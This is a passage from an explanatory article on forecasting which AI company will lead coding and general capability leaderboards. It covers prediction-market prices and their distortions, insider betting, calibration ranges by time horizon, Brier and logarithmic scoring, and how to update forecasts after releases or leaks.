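The market had already been above an outside forecast in March, when Octagon AI, a company that compares market prices with its own model's estimates, put Anthropic at 37.2% and the market had it at 49%. By June the market price was 62%, according to Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*. Octagon's model and the panel both put Anthropic below its market price, but their agreement is less convincing than it looks because they differed on which lab's chances the market had underestimated. Octagon gave Google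 25%, against a market price of 11%, and put OpenAI slightly below its market price.

The equal-labs curve gives a leader a 51% chance of being first 18 weeks later, which was the time left in late August. That is closer to the market's estimate than to the panel's, but the curve is based on ECI, so it is only a rough guide to LiveBench.

If Anthropic wins, the market's Brier score on the yes/no question of whether it would win will be 0.16, and the panel's will be 0.42. If it loses, the scores will be 0.36 and 0.12. The market has the better expected score if Anthropic's true chance was above 47.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

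OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models since August, and Anthropic has stayed ahead on other measures of coding. This makes the traders' view look somewhat better than the panel's, but LiveBench uses its own tasks, and OpenAI's models did well on them in the summer.

### What distorts a price

If the panel had been clearly right, a trader could have made a lot of money by buying contracts that paid out if Anthropic lost. Each would have cost about 40 cents and been worth 65 cents on average. Fees could not explain a gap that large, but there are several reasons why traders may not bother to close a gap of a few cents.

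**Few people trade the long-dated contracts.** In June, Polymarket Explorer showed that 89 people had traded about $10,000 on the contract for the end of 2026, in 1,427 transactions averaging about $7 each. Polymarket's contracts for May 2026 had attracted $8.7 million. On Kalshi's coding contract in August, nobody was offering to buy DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu at any price.

Total volume can also mislead. Traders exchanged $31 million on Polymarket's main contract for the end of 2025, but $8.7 million of it was on Microsoft, which was never a serious candidate. Google, the winner, accounted for $4.2 million. On the version with style control, Mistral attracted more than three times as much trading as Google. One likely explanation is that people bet against companies with almost no chance of winning to earn a small, nearly safe return. Such bets add almost no information about the leading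 labs.

**Unlikely winners can stay overpriced because traders' money is tied up until settlement.** Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of leading in a year, and traders want to earn 5% a year on money the market holds without interest. They would pay at most 0.99/1.05, or 94.3 cents, for a contract that pays $1 if the lab does not lead. The contract on the lab leading could then stay at 5.7 cents, nearly six times its true chance, without giving anyone a reason to correct it. The problem shrinks as settlement approaches because traders get their money back sooner.

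**Long shots have a minimum price.** In August 2026, Robinhood's *Best AI this week* listed Claude at 98 cents and four rivals at one cent each, for a total of $1.02. The usual correction divides each price by the total, which lowers Claude to 96%. But if each rival's true chance was 0.1%, Claude's was above 99%, and the correction made the forecast worse. It shrinks every price by the same proportion, although almost all the excess was in the long shots.

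**Prices that add up to far more than 100% are often not the chances of each company leading on a given date.** PredictMarketCap's list for 2027 had OpenAI at 57%, xAI at 39%, DeepSeek at 25% and four more companies at 5% to 16%, a total of 167%. Google and Anthropic were missing, plausibly because these contracts paid out for any company that reached first place before the deadline and those two already had. If so, dividing OpenAI's price by the total would give a meaningless 34%. The site's prices for March 2026 added up to about 146% and had OpenAI level with Anthropic, although OpenAI's best model was sixth on Arena's text ranking. The site merges prices from Polymarket and Kalshi, whose contracts may have had different rules. It is safer to take a price from the exchange itself and read the rule next to it.

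In December 2025, Polymarket traders gave Anthropic a 36% chance of being bought within a year and OpenAI a 29% chance. Kubinec took these prices as a warning that the markets "may not be the most rational", since few buyers could have afforded either company. By March, the price for OpenAI had fallen to 10%.

### Bets by people who may have known

In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them, as The Information reported. The trades added to suspicions that some people were betting on private information from companies such as OpenAI and Google. Nobody has shown that the four account holders did this, and Kubinec doubted it because an OpenAI employee would be risking a very valuable job for a few thousand dollars.

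In *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, Drew described companies as scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Kalshi's coding contract bars anyone with important non-public information about the result, as well as employees of the organisation that publishes the ranking. An exchange can't easily enforce such a rule against an insider who passes information to a friend.

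Insider trading gives ordinary traders a reason to stay away, because the person on the other side of a bet may already know the answer. Some supporters of prediction markets defend it because it moves the price towards the truth sooner, which helps forecasters who only read the price. But an insider's bet looks the same as a lucky gambler's, especially when a few thousand dollars is enough to move the market.

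Speed is also the best reason to use markets, because traders with money at stake can respond to a leak or a new score within hours. Their prices are especially useful for release dates. In March 2026, traders gave OpenAI a 21% chance of releasing GPT-6 by the end of June and a 78% chance by the end of December. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Someone estimating OpenAI's chance of leading at the end of the year could have used that 78% as the chance of a major release.

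Predicting a model's release date correctly was not enough to predict which lab would lead, though. People who bet on the right date for GPT-5.2 made money, and GPT-5.2 Pro took first place on ECI the day it was released. But a bet that OpenAI would lead Arena at the end of December would have lost, because Google stayed first.

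## How confident to be, and how to check it

A forecaster can reasonably give the lab that leads a broad index today about a 95% chance of leading it in a week, 60% in three months and 35% in a year. Confidence that the leader will be one of a few strong labs, or an American lab, should fall much more slowly.

### Ranges for each horizon

The table is for an index like ECI. Each range is based on the calculated figure in brackets, except those marked J, which are entirely judgement.

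| Time until settlement | Today's leader leads | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google leads | A US lab leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | 90–98% (95%) | 98% or more (99.5%) | 99% or more, J |
| One month | 75–90% (83%) | 97–99% (98%) | 98% or more, J |
| One quarter | 50–70% (59%) | 93–97% (96%) | 96–99% (99.8%) |
| One year | 25–45% (35%) | 80–92%, J | 87–95% (92%) |
| Three years | 15–30%, J | 55–80%, J | 65–88% (79%) |

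In each row, the probabilities should rise from left to right, because today's leader is one of the three labs and all three are American. A forecaster whose probabilities don't rise this way has made a mistake.

The bracketed figures for today's leader come from the survival curve for three equally strong labs. Over a quarter, the range extends to 70% because the lab in first place on ECI was also first 13 weeks later 72% of the time. It goes no higher because most of that record comes from OpenAI's strongest period, and because traders who gave Google a 74% chance for March 2026 were wrong. Higher figures make sense close to settlement. Struct's *Will Google have the third best AI model* shows that in mid-June 2026 traders gave Anthropic a 90% chance of leading at the end of the month, although its newest model was off the market.

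Sometimes the question is whether the leader will still be ahead of one particular rival. With three equal labs, the chance that it will be is 91% after a month, 79% after a quarter and 67% after a year.

The short-range figures for the group of three labs come from multiplying the chance that a new model takes first place (33% within a month and 72% within a quarter) by the chance that it comes from a lab outside the group (about 5%). Beyond a few months the 5% becomes hard to trust, because companies merge or run out of money, and new ones start.

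The figures for US labs start from the eight-point gap between the best American and Chinese models. If each side drifts independently by about 2 points a quarter, the gap's standard deviation is 5.7 points after one year and 9.8 after three. China then has an 8% chance of being ahead after one year and 21% after three. The 2-point drift is an assumption. The quarterly range stops at 99% because a normal curve understates the chance of a sudden jump.

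State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* argues that a Chinese lab could take a visible lead, citing Stanford's view that the performance gap has effectively closed. That view fits Arena, where the best Chinese model would win about 44% of votes against the leader, but not ECI. For a narrow leaderboard, a forecaster should use figures for US labs well below those in the table. Meta is also among the likely leaders on Arena's text ranking.

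### What overconfidence costs

Suppose a favourite wins 60% of the time. A forecaster who always gives it a 60% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). One who always says 90% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%, even though they picked the right favourite.

Any forecast above 70% does worse than a coin flip here. In general, the limit is 2q − 0.5, where q is the favourite's true chance. For a leader with a 59% chance over three months, the limit is 68%.

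People can learn to avoid this. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied 2,860 volunteers who made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. On average, the volunteers were 65.4% sure of their favoured answer and were right 63.3% of the time. They did worst at the extremes, where events they called certain happened 84% of the time and those they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts were especially unreliable soon after a question opened.

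The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, so they are a fair comparison for forecasts made a quarter ahead. They are a poor comparison for forecasts made in the last few days, because the agency left out events it thought were less than 10% or more than 90% likely, and the outcome of an Arena question is often that predictable the day before settlement.

One hour of training cut overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people working alone. They learned to start from base rates, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excess caution. Experience helped less, as forecasters in their third year were about as well calibrated as those in their first.

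Moore and colleagues also found that people who rated themselves as experts on a question were not reliably more accurate. AI may be a partial exception, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that AI experts have outperformed superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, at predicting the course of AI. But a good record on AI progress doesn't justify extra confidence about which lab will be ahead.

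### Scoring several labs at once

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) defines the Brier score for any number of possible answers. With two answers, this score is twice the yes/no version. Brier wrote that forecasters who state only 0% or 100% without the skill to justify it are fooling nobody but themselves, and that those with no skill do best by stating the base rates.

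The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the winner:

logarithmic score = −ln(p_winner)

Lower scores are better, as with the Brier score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes both scores as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Counting correct favourites is not strictly proper, because a forecaster gets the same credit for giving the winner 51% or 99%. Scoring forecasters by the probability they gave the winner is even worse, because someone who believes a lab has a 60% chance would do best by saying 100%.

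The two scores differ most when an unlikely lab wins. The table takes the earlier three-lab example (A 60.4%, B 24.3%, C 15.3%), reserves some probability for any other lab and scales the rest down:

| Reserved for another lab | Brier, A wins | Brier, another lab wins | Logarithmic, A wins | Logarithmic, another lab wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.51 | 4.61 |
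| 0.1% | 0.24 | 1.44 | 0.51 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.50 | infinite |

The Brier score is nearly the same whether a forecaster gave the surprise winner 1% or 0%. Under the logarithmic score, a surprise at 1% adds as much penalty as nine wins by A, and a surprise at 0% adds an infinite penalty that no later forecast can offset. The Brier score is better for a short run of questions, where one upset should not decide the overall result, while the logarithmic score is better for someone who mainly worries about an unexpected leader. Under either score, reserving 5% for a surprise instead of 1% worsens the result very little when A wins.

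Gneiting and Raftery warn that two sets of scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same questions. A forecaster who answers a day before settlement will beat a market price from three months earlier without being any better at forecasting.

University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains a partial remedy, the Brier skill score. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to that of a reference forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who matches the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Measured against a reference that gives every outcome an equal chance, the seven long-range crowd and market forecasts of 2025 and 2026 have skill scores between −0.10 and 0.12. Gneiting and Raftery show that skill scores can reward slightly dishonest forecasts when there are few questions, so they are better for reviewing a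 record than for deciding what to pay forecasters.

### Checking calibration with a dozen questions

A forecaster who answers one question a month has twelve results after a year. If the favourites win 60% of the time, the standard error of the measured hit rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/12), or about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take 96 questions, or eight years.

Twelve independent questions can still be enough to reveal gross overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twelve favourites a 90% chance and seven win. If those forecasts were accurate, the chance of seven or fewer winning was only 0.4%. If the forecaster had instead given each favourite 70%, that chance would be 28%, so the same result would be almost no evidence of overconfidence.

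Brier had 85 rain forecasts, enough to sort them by probability. Rain fell after only half of the forecasts that gave it 80% or more, so the forecasters needed to lower their high probabilities. A dozen forecasts are too few to sort this way, so it is better to pool them. The sum of the probabilities given to the favourites is the expected number of wins, which can be compared with the actual number. The standard deviation of the number of wins is √Σp(1 − p), where p is the probability given to each favourite.

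In the seven long-range crowd and market forecasts, for example, the favourites had chances of 36%, 52%, 74%, 65%, 41%, 34% and 55%, so about 3.6 should have won, give or take 1.3, and four did. These results show no sign of general overconfidence, although the two strongest favourites, at 74% and 65%, both lost. Both forecasts favoured Google in the first half of 2026, so the two losses are closer to one miss than two.

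The main difficulty in checking a record of ranking forecasts is that several questions can depend on the same model. Good Judgment Open (2025) recorded a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place on Arena's text ranking in May 2025, and did so again for an October question and a November question. Someone who was right about that one model could have answered all three questions correctly.

The equal-labs curve implies a correlation of about 0.72 between who leads in one month and who leads in the next. If a forecaster makes all twelve monthly forecasts in January, they give only about as much information as 2.6 independent questions, and the standard error rises from 14 points to 31. Making a new forecast each month helps, because the forecaster can take account of who is already ahead.

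Luck matters a lot even in a contest with many unrelated questions, such as the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with about fifty. According to Astral Codex Ten, only two of the ten best humans in spring 2026 were in the top ten partway through the summer. A forecaster should therefore be cautious about giving extreme probabilities until they have a long record. Moore and colleagues' results suggest treating an untested 95% as about 90%.

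### Questions that give more evidence

Using more measures is the easiest way to get more results. Besides the main index, Epoch AI publishes versions of ECI for separate fields, including cybersecurity. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a field to get a score, so some models will be missing. It also helps to choose fields where the labs' strengths differ, since five leaderboards with the same leader add little information.

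Pairwise questions, such as whether Anthropic will rank above Google, use information that a question about first place ignores. In one set of scores from summer 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.0, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1, Meta's Muse Spark 154.6 and xAI's Grok 4.3 148.9. Of the ten possible pairs, two were less than a point apart and eight were more than five points apart. First place depended on one of the two close pairs, but a forecaster who understood the field could have answered most of the other pairwise questions with confidence.

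Wide gaps can still close. By late October, Google had a model at 166, above both of the summer's leaders.

Forecasters can also predict the size of the gap. The continuous ranked probability score, which Gneiting and Raftery recommend for numerical forecasts, compares a whole range of possible values with the result and gives a score in the same units as the forecast. Lower scores are better. Suppose three forecasters all expect Anthropic to lead OpenAI by 2 ECI points, and OpenAI ends up ahead by 1. A forecaster who gave a normal curve with a standard deviation of 4 points scores 1.8, one who gave a standard deviation of 1 scores 2.4, and one who gave only the single number scores 3.0. All three named the wrong leader, but the first had a better idea of how uncertain the race was.

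The rule should specify whether the gap is measured in points or months, because the frontier rises in uneven steps and the two measures can differ. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points and four months. If the frontier rose steadily at 14 points a year, 8 points would be about seven months.

### Common errors

| Error | Sign that reveals it | Correction |
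|---|---|---|
| Carrying confidence from a timeline forecast over to a lab | The reasons, such as more computing power for everyone, would support a rival equally well | Find a reason that applies to one lab |
| Treating the latest release as a trend | The forecast for next year moved about as much as the one for next month | Return the long-range forecast most of the way to its old value |
| Ignoring rivals' next releases | The forecaster has no likely date for each rival's next model | Estimate every lab's chance of a release before settlement |
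| Mistaking one board for general ability | The forecast names the "best" lab but no measure | Repeat it for two other boards |
| Forgetting unlisted labs | The named labs' chances add up to 100% | Reserve a few per cent, and more at long horizons |

The error about leaderboards is easy to make because a lab can optimize for a particular one. Singh and colleagues open their study of Arena with the economist Charles Goodhart's warning that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target.

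Sometimes the winner isn't one of the listed candidates. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* resolved to "Another organization". Small teams have a better chance in an open contest than on a broad index, so this result supports keeping an answer for unlisted winners but not giving it a large share of the probability. Moore and colleagues' website required a probability for every possible answer, with a total of 100%. They cite earlier research that found this stops people from inflating the one answer they are thinking about.

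### Updating after a release, a delay or a leak

When a new model takes first place, the forecaster should change the near-term forecasts a lot and the distant ones very little. With three equal labs, leading today instead of trailing adds 74 percentage points to a lab's chance of leading one month later, 38 points three months later, about 15 six months later and 2 a year later. A bigger change to the distant forecasts needs evidence that the lab itself has become stronger, such as two releases in a row that beat the trend by more than its models usually do.

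A lab's probability of leading should fall when it releases a model that doesn't take the lead, even if that model is better than its old one. The release was the lab's most likely chance to take the lead before the deadline.

The effect of **a delay** depends on whether the new release date falls after the question settles. In the three-lab example, lab A leads and has a 60% chance of staying ahead. If B's model slips past the deadline, B's chance drops to zero and A's rises to 82%. The forecast should change much less if the question settles after the new date.

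When a release date appears to leak, the forecaster should ask how often such a report would appear if no release were coming. Suppose B has a 50% chance of a release before the deadline, and a website reports a date. If a report like this would appear 60% of the time when a release is coming and 15% of the time when it isn't, the odds of a release become 4 to 1, or 80%. A's chance of leading then falls to 47%, as in the hand count. The leaked date isn't evidence that the model will be good, so the chance that it takes first place *if released* should stay the same.

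Google's position on Arena's text ranking shows how the adjustments work together. On 5 December 2026, a question that settles on 31 December has just under four weeks to run. On the curve, the leader has about an 84% chance of still being first when it settles. Google's chance looks higher because it held the top two places in late November, Anthropic has paused general releases, and OpenAI had no model in the top ten. Meta is the main threat, 15 points behind. About 90% seems reasonable for Google, although the size of the adjustment is a judgement. Anyone using this estimate for the Polymarket contract should first check the scores without style control.

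### Planning without naming a winner

A planner can often act on the probabilities directly. Suppose it takes a government team 1 unit of resources per lab to prepare to test its models, with agreements and trained staff, and being unprepared at the lab that leads would do harm equivalent to 10 units. Preparation is then worthwhile for every lab with more than a 10% chance of leading. If three labs have chances of 40%, 35% and 20%, and all others together have 5%, the team should prepare for those three, which gives it a 95% chance of being ready. If the harm were only 4 units, the threshold would be 25%, and preparing for two labs would be enough.

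Gneiting and Raftery connect this threshold, the cost-loss ratio, to the choice of score. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. A planner deciding whether to prepare for a lab that is unlikely to lead should therefore judge forecasters by the logarithmic score.

A buyer can decide now how to choose a lab and make the choice later, for example by signing a three-month contract and then testing each lab's top models on the company's own work. Safety planners can similarly write agreements that take effect when *any* lab's model reaches a stated level of ability. They can use a timeline forecast to decide when the agreements must be ready, and a ranking forecast to decide how many labs need to sign.
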